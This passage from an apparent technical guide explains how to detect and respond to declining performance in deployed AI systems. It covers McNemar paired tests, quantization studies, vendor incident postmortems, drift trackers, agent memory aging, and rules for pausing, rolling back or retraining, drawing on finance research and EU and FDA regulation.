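If neither the graders nor the tasks explain the decline, the next step is to run the old and current versions on the same questions and grade both with the same grader. Suppose the old version answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the current one answers 582.

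| | Present version right | Present version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 570 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 12 | 388 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. The fall is 1.8 points and its standard error is 2.2 points, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.21. By this test, the decline could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses the 42 questions on which the two versions differ. The other 958 questions contribute nothing to the difference. If the versions are equally good, each of the 42 changes is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

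p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of 30 or more heads in 42 tosses is 0.004, so the decline is very unlikely to be luck. An unpaired test would need more than 10,000 questions for each version to give such a small p-value for the same fall.

We can be more confident that the score fell than about how far it fell. The paired standard error is 0.65 points, so the 95% range for the fall is about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many answers changed in total. If the same net loss of 18 had come from 150 losses and 132 gains, the p-value would be about 0.16.

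The operator should run both versions over the same period, alternating between them. Otherwise, an hour of server trouble could affect only one version and look like deterioration. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, so ten questions about one document should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided form of McNemar's test to check whether faster ways of running a language model make it less accurate. They compared each variant with the original model on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Some variants, such as a repeated run or a run on other hardware, should have made no difference. Others used *quantization*, which stores or processes numbers with fewer bits. The table gives some of their results, where a negative fall is a gain.

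| Model and change | Answers whose mark changed | Fall in accuracy | One-sided p-value, all benchmarks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same run repeated | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different hardware | 2.7% | −0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and stored context | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
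| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | less than 0.00000000000001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and stored context | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The results show why simple limits work badly. A rule that ignores falls of up to 2 points would have missed the losses of 0.79 and 1.73 points. A rule that raises an alarm when 5% of the marks change would have flagged the FP8 version, which lost no accuracy.

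Kübler and colleagues also use a test based on the benchmark with the clearest loss, and another that combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks. They flag a variant if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. Their claim to detect a fall of 0.3 points with confidence is therefore too strong. The three tests gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 for that fall, and it was one of 17 comparisons.

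They suggest reducing the compute the test needs by removing questions whose mark rarely changes. They ran the 8B model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions got the same mark every time. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those whose marks changed under two kinds of quantization. But an operator looking for an unknown fault should keep some questions that the healthy system always gets right, since failures on those are the most informative.

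Running the same model in different serving software can help separate a problem with the model from a problem with the software. A 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model in other serving software, the loss was much smaller, so they suspected a bug in the first serving software.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

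Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. The three faults behind the complaints of spring 2026 were in Claude Code instead. The table covers all six.

| Fault | In force | Requests or users affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Investigation after user reports |
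| Stray foreign characters and obvious code errors | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to three models | Investigation after user reports |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | From late August to 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5, and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to other models | Staff saw it in Haiku 3.5; user reports pointed to Opus 3 |
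| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | User complaints |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Investigation after user reports |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users of three models | Tests that removed one line of the instructions at a time |

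The small share of misrouted requests helps explain why a benchmark could miss the first fault. If a model with a 60% pass rate failed every misrouted request, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower its pass rate by about half a percentage point. Detecting a drop that small would take about 65,000 fresh tasks, according to the earlier window formula. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the real effect on a benchmark was probably even smaller.

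Users can be better placed to notice such a fault because each sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who sends 50 has a 33% chance of at least one bad response. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the incident had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more, because after one message was misrouted, later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

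Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. On 29 August, a routine change to the distribution of traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints surged that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

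In 2026 Anthropic narrowed the search early by confirming that the service developers use to access its models directly, without Claude Code, was unaffected. The fault therefore had to lie in Claude Code's prompts and software.

Anthropic still took more than a week to trace the loss of earlier reasoning in Claude Code. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it went on clearing it at every turn, so the model lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the fault hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers.

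The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing before release. After the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each line in the model's instructions. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop mentioned earlier, in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The worst result from a large set of tests could easily be due to chance, but this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic did not publish the number of test items or the margin of error.

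Some users took their own measurements. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Such files can include long, interrupted work that a benchmark leaves out. But the user's projects and habits also change over time, so a trend in the files alone cannot show that the product caused it.

### The review of Codex

Complaints can also grow without a large fault to explain them. In autumn 2025, more users of OpenAI's programming agent Codex began to say it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week proposing possible causes and testing each one. They found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

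The engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and each recent version of the program. They also tested two months of prompt changes and compared runs with and without web search. Neither the prompts nor web search had made Codex worse. The engineers found that newer software added two blank lines to each request, but concluded that this had no effect on performance.

The engineers did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and they removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse in sessions where it had to summarise the conversation several times to make room for more. This was partly a change in use, because a growing share of sessions were long enough to need a summary. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex, and the engineers advised them to keep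 their setups simple.

The review is good evidence against a large fault in the parts that the engineers tested, but OpenAI ran it and published no pass rates or margins of error. According to a user, johnzfitch, the review also missed at least one bug. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces the bug to a release of 1 October 2025, a month before the review appeared. On 8 January 2026 he reported its cause and a way to reproduce it. The engineers found no large common cause, but the complaints may still have been justified.

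### What public trackers can detect

Several independent trackers now test commercial coding agents on fixed benchmarks. Because the tasks and the automated grader stay the same, a lasting fall in scores suggests a problem with the agent or the service that runs it, but cannot show which.

The main limitation is sample size. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change has to exceed 13.8 points with a day's 50 results, 4.8 points with a week's 350, and 2.3 points with a month's 1,400.

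The daily limit matches the 95% range for a single day's score when the pass rate is about 55%. It therefore suits a comparison with a well-measured long-run average. Two individual days both have noise, so they would have to differ by about 19.5 points. (If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, these limits are too wide.)

By these figures, the tracker would probably have missed the fault that caused a 3% drop in Anthropic's evaluation. The instruction behind it was in force for four days, or 200 tasks, which gives a limit of nearly 7 points. A month's data could reveal a lasting 3-point fall, but these four days would be averaged with many unaffected ones. The tracker would probably never trigger the fault in idle sessions, because an automated test wouldn't normally pause for an hour.

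The article on the tracker suggests using other measurements to narrow down the cause. If the pass rate falls while the agent uses its tools more often, the agent may be trying one action after another without making progress. If tasks take longer but the agent doesn't write more text, the servers may be slow.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily pass rates with 90% confidence intervals. Even if an agent never changed, its true pass rate would fall outside the interval on about nine or ten of the 95 days, and the agent would seem to have declined on about half of those days.

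AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) instead looks for lasting falls with the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that compares each result with the running average. Each detector needs at least ten days of results on the current version of the test, so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in the model. On 8 November 2026 the site had 75 detectors for 25 models, and none had raised an alarm. This suggests that there were no large, lasting falls, but small or brief ones could still have occurred.

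### Agents that get worse while the model stays the same

An agent that stores information between sessions can deteriorate even if nobody changes its model, prompts or tools. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark, AgingBench, to study this. They generated conversation histories, usually 50 sessions long, in which facts appeared, changed and became easy to confuse with similar facts. At ten points along the way, they asked the agent about those facts without letting the questions alter its memory. They tested ten memory systems and six models.

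They distinguish four ways in which a memory can fail. The agent may drop details when it writes or rewrites its notes. It may keep a fact but fail to find it among similar ones, for example by giving one client's budget instead of another's. It may give an old value after a fact has changed. Maintenance can also damage the memory, for example when the operator replaces the model that writes the notes.

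The next table compares two memory systems, each with an older and a newer model.

| Memory system | Model | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Outdated answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all conversations and searches them | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
| Keeps all conversations and searches them | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
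| Notes that the model writes itself | GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
| Notes that the model writes itself | GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

The newer model made a large difference when it wrote the notes but almost none when a search program selected its input. An operator who responds to a decline by installing a stronger model may therefore gain very little, and the change can also do harm. In the worst case, a run in which the model maintaining the notes was replaced lost 64 percentage points more of the stored facts than an identical run without the replacement. Systems that kept whole conversations lost nothing when the model was replaced.

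Zhu and colleagues ask the agent the same questions under three conditions to find the faulty stage. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, it receives every relevant item in its own memory, as if its search were perfect. In the third, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. If its accuracy is 50%, 65% and 90% respectively, poor searching accounts for 15 points of error and poor note-taking for 25. The remaining 10 points are mistakes the model makes even when given the right passages.

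These figures suggest where to start repairs, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show exactly how much each cause contributed. Their histories are also artificial. Losses may be larger in real use, because accuracy fell further when the agent had to use a remembered fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when it answered a direct question. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, so users might not notice the errors.

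### Calendar time, amount of use and task length

Problems caused by accumulated memory grow with use, so they are easy to mistake for a decline over calendar time. Comparing old and new accounts on the same day can separate the two. A faulty release should make both groups worse on the same date, while accumulated memory should make old accounts do worse than new ones on the same tasks.

An unchanged agent is also more likely to fail on longer tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 61% of 50-step tasks. If all its users moved from 10-step to 50-step tasks over a year, its pass rate would drop by about 30 points even though the agent had not deteriorated.

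Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured this effect in nine models, using 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks. Despite its title, the paper deals with the number of steps in a task, not the age of the agent. In one experiment, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. The r^H formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but not in this one, since 87% with eight links would imply about 76% with sixteen.

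The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

The operator can check for this effect by comparing pass rates on tasks of equal length from different months. If the pass rate has fallen at every length, longer tasks cannot be the whole explanation. If it has stayed the same at every length and users now set longer tasks, the lower overall pass rate comes from the change in use.

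## When should a decline lead to a pause, a rollback or retraining?

A pause makes sense when the expected harm of leaving the system running exceeds the expected harm of stopping it, even if nobody yet knows the cause of the decline. A rollback, which restores an earlier version, makes sense only if that version does better on the tasks users bring now. Retraining makes sense only if new data can fix the problem. It can update a model to reflect a change in tax law, but it can't fix a decline caused by an overloaded server or a grader who has become stricter.

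Finance has a formula for the value of a pause. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, study rules that move an investor's money from a strategy into a safe asset after a certain loss. Such a rule changes the average return by

p₀ × (r_f − E[r | stopped]),

where p₀ is the share of time that the money is out of the strategy, r_f is the return on the safe asset, and E[r | stopped] is what the strategy would have earned on average during those times. If returns are independent, past losses reveal nothing about future returns, so the strategy's expected return is the same during the stop as at any other time. Kaminski and Lo assume that the strategy normally earns more than the safe asset. With independent returns, the rule therefore always lowers the average return.

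For an AI system, the safe asset is whatever handles the tasks during a pause, such as human staff. Suppose the staff can complete 50% of the tasks in the time available, while the system completes 60% if it is sound and 40% if it has deteriorated. If q is the probability that it has deteriorated, the system is expected to complete 60 − 20q per cent of the tasks, so pausing it increases the number completed only if q is more than one half. But if a deteriorated system would do 100 times as much harm as the pause, a 1% chance of deterioration is enough to justify pausing.

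A single severe failure can justify a pause even if the scores haven't declined. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the operator has learned that it can do so, even if the pass rate hasn't changed. The pass rate is also poor evidence that the agent is safe to restart. If the failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, a re-test on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. Before restarting the agent, the operator needs to find the cause or remove the agent's ability to delete files. A rollback may not help, because the earlier version may have the same flaw but not have been given the task that triggers it.

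### A graded response

Because the responses differ in cost, an operator can ask for more evidence before taking the more expensive ones.

| Step | Evidence required | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The drawdown or CUSUM passes a low first threshold | Saves the logs, the memory and the present version, then checks the graders and the mix of tasks |
| Paired re-test | Those checks do not explain the decline | Runs the old and present versions on the same fresh tasks and applies McNemar's test |
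| Restriction | The re-test confirms a loss, or the operator can't run it soon enough | Sends the system fewer or less risky tasks, and has a person approve any action that can't be undone |
| Pause | The expected harm under the restriction still exceeds the cost of stopping, or a severe failure has an unknown cause | Moves all tasks to the fallback until there is evidence that the system is safe to restart |

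The operator can take the steps out of order. A severe failure leads directly to a pause, and a rollback can follow as soon as the old version outperforms the current one in the re-test.

The first alarm can be more sensitive if a re-test has to confirm the decline before the operator acts. For the system that passes 60% of 50 fresh tasks a day, a CUSUM set to detect a fall to 50% takes about eight days on average if it alone must keep false alarms to one in 10,000 days. If the operator accepts a false warning every 100 days, it takes about four. A re-test on fresh tasks with a 1% false alarm rate then dismisses 99 of every 100 false warnings, which brings the rate of unnecessary action back to one in 10,000 days. To confirm a real 10-point fall 95% of the time, the re-test needs about 770 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. It must not reuse the results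 that raised the warning, because those are low partly because the alarm selects for low results.

Restricting a system to a tenth of its usual traffic also reduces its live results to a tenth of the usual rate, so the evidence for lifting the restriction takes ten times as long to collect unless the operator adds test tasks.

Rej and colleagues advise erring on the side of caution. This makes sense for the first two steps, where a mistake wastes some staff time and computation. It is less clearly right for a pause, which can leave users without a service they depend on.

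### Why a useless repair seems to work

Operators usually act when scores are unusually low. Such scores are usually due partly to bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so the next score tends to be higher whatever the operator does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the example system's true pass rate stays at 60%, and the operator retrains it after any day on which it scores 44% or less. Scores on those days average about 42%. If the retraining has no effect, the next day's score still averages 60%, an apparent gain of 18 points, and the score rises more than 98% of the time. Even retraining that lowers the true pass rate to 55% can look successful, because the next day's score is still about 13 points higher on average than the score that prompted it.

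A cumulative surplus can give the same false impression. A sound system is, by definition, losing reward while its surplus falls to a deep low. After that, its expected gain per episode is the usual one, so the curve seems to turn around when the repair is made.

The remedy is to run an unchanged copy of the system alongside the repaired one as a concurrent control. If both copies recover equally, the repair probably didn't cause the recovery. Randomly assigning tasks to the two copies also prevents a change in the tasks from biasing the result, as it could in a before-and-after comparison. In the example, detecting a true gain of 5 points with 80% power takes about 1,200 tasks per copy if the copies work on separate tasks, or about 24 days at 50 tasks a day each. The operator can finish sooner by running both copies on a large stored set of recent tasks, which is also safer if the unchanged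 copy might harm users.

### What investors learned from dismissing managers

Investors face a similar decision when a fund manager does badly. According to *Drawdowns* (van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020), investors routinely use drawdown to decide where to place money and when to withdraw it. A manager's skill can fade, for example because competitors copy the strategy, key staff leave or the fund grows too large. But the investor sees only the returns, which are mostly noise.

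Dismissing investment managers has not clearly improved returns. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied hiring and dismissal decisions by 3,400 organisations that run pension and similar plans, from 1994 to 2003. These organisations hired managers after large gains relative to the market, but the gains did not continue. The managers they dismissed typically went on to earn about as much as the market, and sometimes more. When an organisation replaced one manager with another, its returns would have been no different if it had kept the old one. Some dismissals had other causes, so this is not a pure test of reacting to losses. But it suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on a replacement's record at the time of selection, which probably includes some luck.

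Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003), in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers*, proposed CUSUM as a faster way to notice fading skill. They set out to answer the common claim that it takes 40 years to tell whether a manager beats the market, and reported that CUSUM can detect a manager who merely matches it in 40 months. The software documentation *cusumActMgr* (Uthaisaad, 2022) gives the settings. A good manager has an information ratio of 0.5, meaning that the yearly return above a benchmark averages half its standard deviation. The test looks for a fall to zero. With an average of 84 months between false alarms, it detects the fall in 41 months, whereas a conventional test would take 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. (The earlier continuous formula for CUSUM also gives a delay of about 41 months at this false alarm rate.)

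The comparison with 16 years makes CUSUM look better than it is. A t-statistic of 2 has about a 2% chance of occurring by luck in a single test, while this CUSUM raises a false alarm about a skilled manager every seven years on average. An investor with 100 skilled managers would have about 14 false alarms a year. If managers lose their skill once every ten years on average, about six alarms in ten will be false. An alarm can therefore justify looking more closely at a manager, but not dismissing them.

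Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) uses the alarm in that way. The firm applied a modified CUSUM to funds that invest in shares, using data from 1993 to 2020, and followed managers for three years after each alarm. Only 52.8% of them failed to improve, so dismissing every manager at the alarm would have been right little more than half the time. The firm then asked three further questions:

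- whether the manager had done better than close peers with a similar style
- whether those peers had done well over the long term
- whether the peers had also done badly during the decline

Of the managers for whom all three answers were yes, 62.1% recovered. Keeping those managers and dismissing the rest would have been right 59.5% of the time. The improvement is modest, and no independent party has tested the method. But comparing with peers is useful for AI systems too. If several unrelated models score lower on the same tasks in the same week, a problem with the tasks or the graders is the first explanation to check.

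Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask how large a loss should end a manager's employment, and how long a recovery should take. If profits are independent and normal, with mean m and standard deviation s per period, the total after t periods has only a 5% chance of being below

mt − 1.645 s√t.

This lower limit falls at first, because early on the noise grows faster than the gain. It is lowest after t* = (1.645 s/2m)² periods and returns to zero after (1.645 s/m)², which is 4t*. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the values of m and s, and the same is true at other confidence levels. Bailey and López de Prado call this the triple penance rule. For an agent that gains a tenth of a standard deviation per episode, the limit reaches its lowest point of −6.8 s after about 68 episodes, and returns to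 zero about 203 episodes later. (These figures apply to the total since a fixed starting date. The normal drawdown from a peak is deeper, because the peak is chosen afterwards.)

They also found that ignoring the correlation between one period's profit and the next can lead to underestimating a hedge fund's potential loss by as much as 70%. They estimate that some funds may therefore be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to. Under the exponential law for drawdowns, if correlation triples the long-run variance, a sound system will exceed a depth it was supposed to exceed only 5% of the time about 37% of the time. An operator who automatically pauses an agent at that depth will often pause it unnecessarily if good and bad episodes come in runs.

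An operator who has kept the old version of an AI system can run it and the present one on the same thousand tasks in an afternoon. An investor judging a manager gets only twelve monthly returns a year and can't run the manager of five years ago on this year's market. It would therefore be a mistake for the operator to wait years, as investors do, when a paired re-test is available, or to copy investors who dismiss managers on returns alone.

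### Limits that stop a system for good

A drawdown limit can also control how much risk a system takes before the limit is reached. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, works out which investments are safe if an account must never fall more than a set percentage below its peak. The account's cushion is

C = V − (1 − d_max) × V_max,

where V is its present value, V_max its running peak and d_max the permitted percentage drawdown. An investment is safe if and only if its worst possible loss, including costs, is no larger than the cushion. Suppose an account has peaked at $100 with a limit of 10%, so its floor is $90. At $95 the cushion is $5. If an investment can lose at most 20% in a period, the account can safely put $25 into it. At $90 the cushion is zero, and the only safe investment is none.

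At that point the account is stuck, because it can't earn back its losses without taking a risk. If its cash earns interest, the cushion grows back, but slowly. If the peak never expires, a temporary loss halts trading permanently, and no one can tell from the halted account whether the strategy has recovered.

*On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023) adds a restart to the rule. When the drawdown comes within a small margin of the limit, the rule sets the recorded drawdown back to zero and continues with smaller investments, reducing them more the later the restart happens. Hsieh tested the rule on a world share fund from January 2020 to September 2022, with a limit of 10% and a margin of 1 percentage point.

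| Policy | Return over the period | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the fund and hold it | 10.64% | 34.24% |
| Drawdown limit without restarts | −8.42% | 10.00% |
| Drawdown limit with restarts | 20.97% | 10.00% |

The version without restarts lost money in the crash of early 2020 and missed much of the recovery. This is only one period, and it favors restarts because the market rose again. If the market had kept falling, each restart would have added a loss. The rule also guarantees the limit only from one restart to the next. Two successive declines of 9% leave an account 17% below its original peak, and three leave it 25% below, although the drawdown recorded since each restart never reaches 10%.

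Evidence on simpler exit rules is mixed. Kaminski and Lo applied stop-loss rules to share-index futures from 1993 to 2011, moving the money into bonds after losses. One version of the rule raised the return by 1.5% and lowered its volatility by 5%. They suggest it worked because losses tended to continue, unlike in a random walk. In *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, Varma looked at nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds and found that mechanical drawdown rules rarely worked. Both results can be right, because an exit rule's value depends on whether losses persist. In AI systems, they persist if a release has introduced a bug, but not if the system has just had an unlucky day.

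An AI operator also needs a different rule for restarting. In Kaminski and Lo's rule, the investor returns after a single period in which the strategy gains more than a set amount, which a trader can check by calculating what the strategy would have earned. A paused AI system produces no results to check unless the operator keeps running it on stored tasks, or on live tasks without using its answers. One good day is also weak evidence of recovery, because at 50 tasks a day, a system whose pass rate has fallen to 50% still scores 60% or more on about one day in ten. The operator should instead set the size of the restart test before the pause begins, then return traffic in stages.

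Reducing an investment doesn't have an exact equivalent either. Halving an investment halves the possible loss, but halving an agent's traffic only halves the number of chances to make a serious mistake. The agent can still delete an entire database in one task. Taking away its permission to delete data limits the loss more directly.

### Automatic rollback

Reinforcement-learning researchers have automated rollbacks during training. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, alternate between 30 episodes of training and 20 episodes of evaluation, and save each evaluated policy with its rewards. They then compare every reward of the present policy with every reward of an earlier one and calculate

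ρ = the share of pairs in which the present policy's reward is higher.

If any earlier policy has a ρ below 0.1, the method restores the one with the lowest ρ, which beats the present policy by the widest margin. This improved the results of DDPG on five of six simulated robot tasks and didn't harm those of TD3, a newer, more stable algorithm.

The threshold of 0.1 is much stricter than a 10% significance level. If two policies are equally good and their rewards never tie, ρ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09 when each is run for 20 episodes. A value below 0.1 is more than four standard deviations below that average, so the method restores an old policy only after a very large fall. That caution seems sensible for a learning system, where small falls are common and often temporary. A deployed system would need a larger test to detect a loss of a few points.

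The formula also fails on pass-or-fail tasks, because it counts a tie against the present policy. Suppose a system passes 95% of its tasks both before and after an update. The present policy does strictly better only when it passes and the old one fails, which happens in about 5% of pairs (0.95 × 0.05). An operator who used the 0.1 threshold would repeatedly roll back a system whose performance had not changed. Counting each tie as half a win restores the average of 0.5.

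Dasagi and colleagues compare the present policy with rewards saved earlier, which is reasonable in a simulation that stays the same. A deployed system's tasks change, so its operator should retest the old version on current tasks before a rollback. The old version may also lack security fixes or be unable to read memory the new version has written.

### When retraining pays

Early research on retraining looked for changes in the data. *Retrain or Not Retrain* (Vovk et al., 2021) proposed using conformal test martingales, the bets on the ranks of new scores described earlier, to signal that a prediction model needs retraining. The signal shows only that the data have changed, which may not hurt the model, and retraining may cost more than it saves.

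Simple arithmetic can settle the second point if performance declines steadily and each retraining fully restores it. Let R be the cost of retraining, and let the daily loss grow by a each day. If the operator retrains every T days, the average cost per day is

R/T + aT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2R/a). Suppose a system handles 1,000 tasks a day, its pass rate slips by 0.1 points a day, and each extra failure costs $1. The daily loss then grows by $1 a day. If retraining costs $5,000, the best interval is 100 days and the average cost is $100 a day. Retraining twice or half as often raises the cost to $125, so a rough estimate of the rate of decline is good enough. If performance instead drops suddenly at unpredictable times, a fixed schedule wastes money between the drops and reacts late to them, and an alarm followed by a re-test is the better trigger.

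The formula fails if retraining does not reverse the decline. An operator can check this before retraining the full model by training a small version on recent data and comparing it with an equally small version trained on the old data. If the two do equally well on recent tasks, the recent data contain little that would help. The operator also has to check the answers in the recent data. If a faulty system produced them, or if its faults influenced which tasks users brought, retraining can make the fault permanent. After retraining, the operator needs to test the new model on old tasks as well as recent ones, because retraining may have made it worse at the old ones.

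### Resetting the peak after a change

A running peak applies only to the version that set it, so after a rollback or a new release, the operator should start a new drawdown and CUSUM calculation for the version now in use.

The new version also needs its own reference period. Until that is complete, the operator can keep using the old reference value k, so that the system is always tested. If the new version performs better, the operator should raise k so that a fall back to the old level still triggers an alarm. Lowering k is riskier because it accepts a loss as normal, but it is justified if the tasks have become harder. The operator can confirm this by running the old version on them.

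Repeated resets can hide small losses that add up, so the operator also needs a second limit, measured from the original version and never reset. Suppose each release may score up to 3 points below the one before it, and the second limit allows a total loss of 5 points. If every release loses 2 points, each one stays within the first limit, but the total loss reaches 6 points at the third release and exceeds the second limit. The operator should measure the total loss by running the original version again on current tasks, since its old scores come from old tasks and perhaps from different graders.

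The decision is hardest when an investigation finds no cause for an alarm. The operator has to reset the CUSUM to go on using it, but should keep a record of the alarm. If false alarms occur once every 2,000 days on average, the chance of two or more in a given 100 days is about one in 800. A second alarm soon after the first is therefore strong evidence of a fault, even if the first investigation found nothing.

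### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 72, a provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

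None of these articles sets how many points a score must fall before anyone has to act. "Reason to think" is a lower standard than statistical proof, so a provider can't wait for a significant result if a severe failure has already shown the danger. Article 15 comes closest to setting a numerical reference, since it requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A fall below that figure would be hard to dismiss as normal variation if the test was large enough.

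Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can ask the agency to authorise certain changes in advance, including retraining. The plan has to describe each change, its risks and the tests that the updated device must pass. The guidance is not binding and sets no general limit on how far performance may fall. The manufacturer proposes the pass marks for its own device, and the agency reviews them before authorising the plan.
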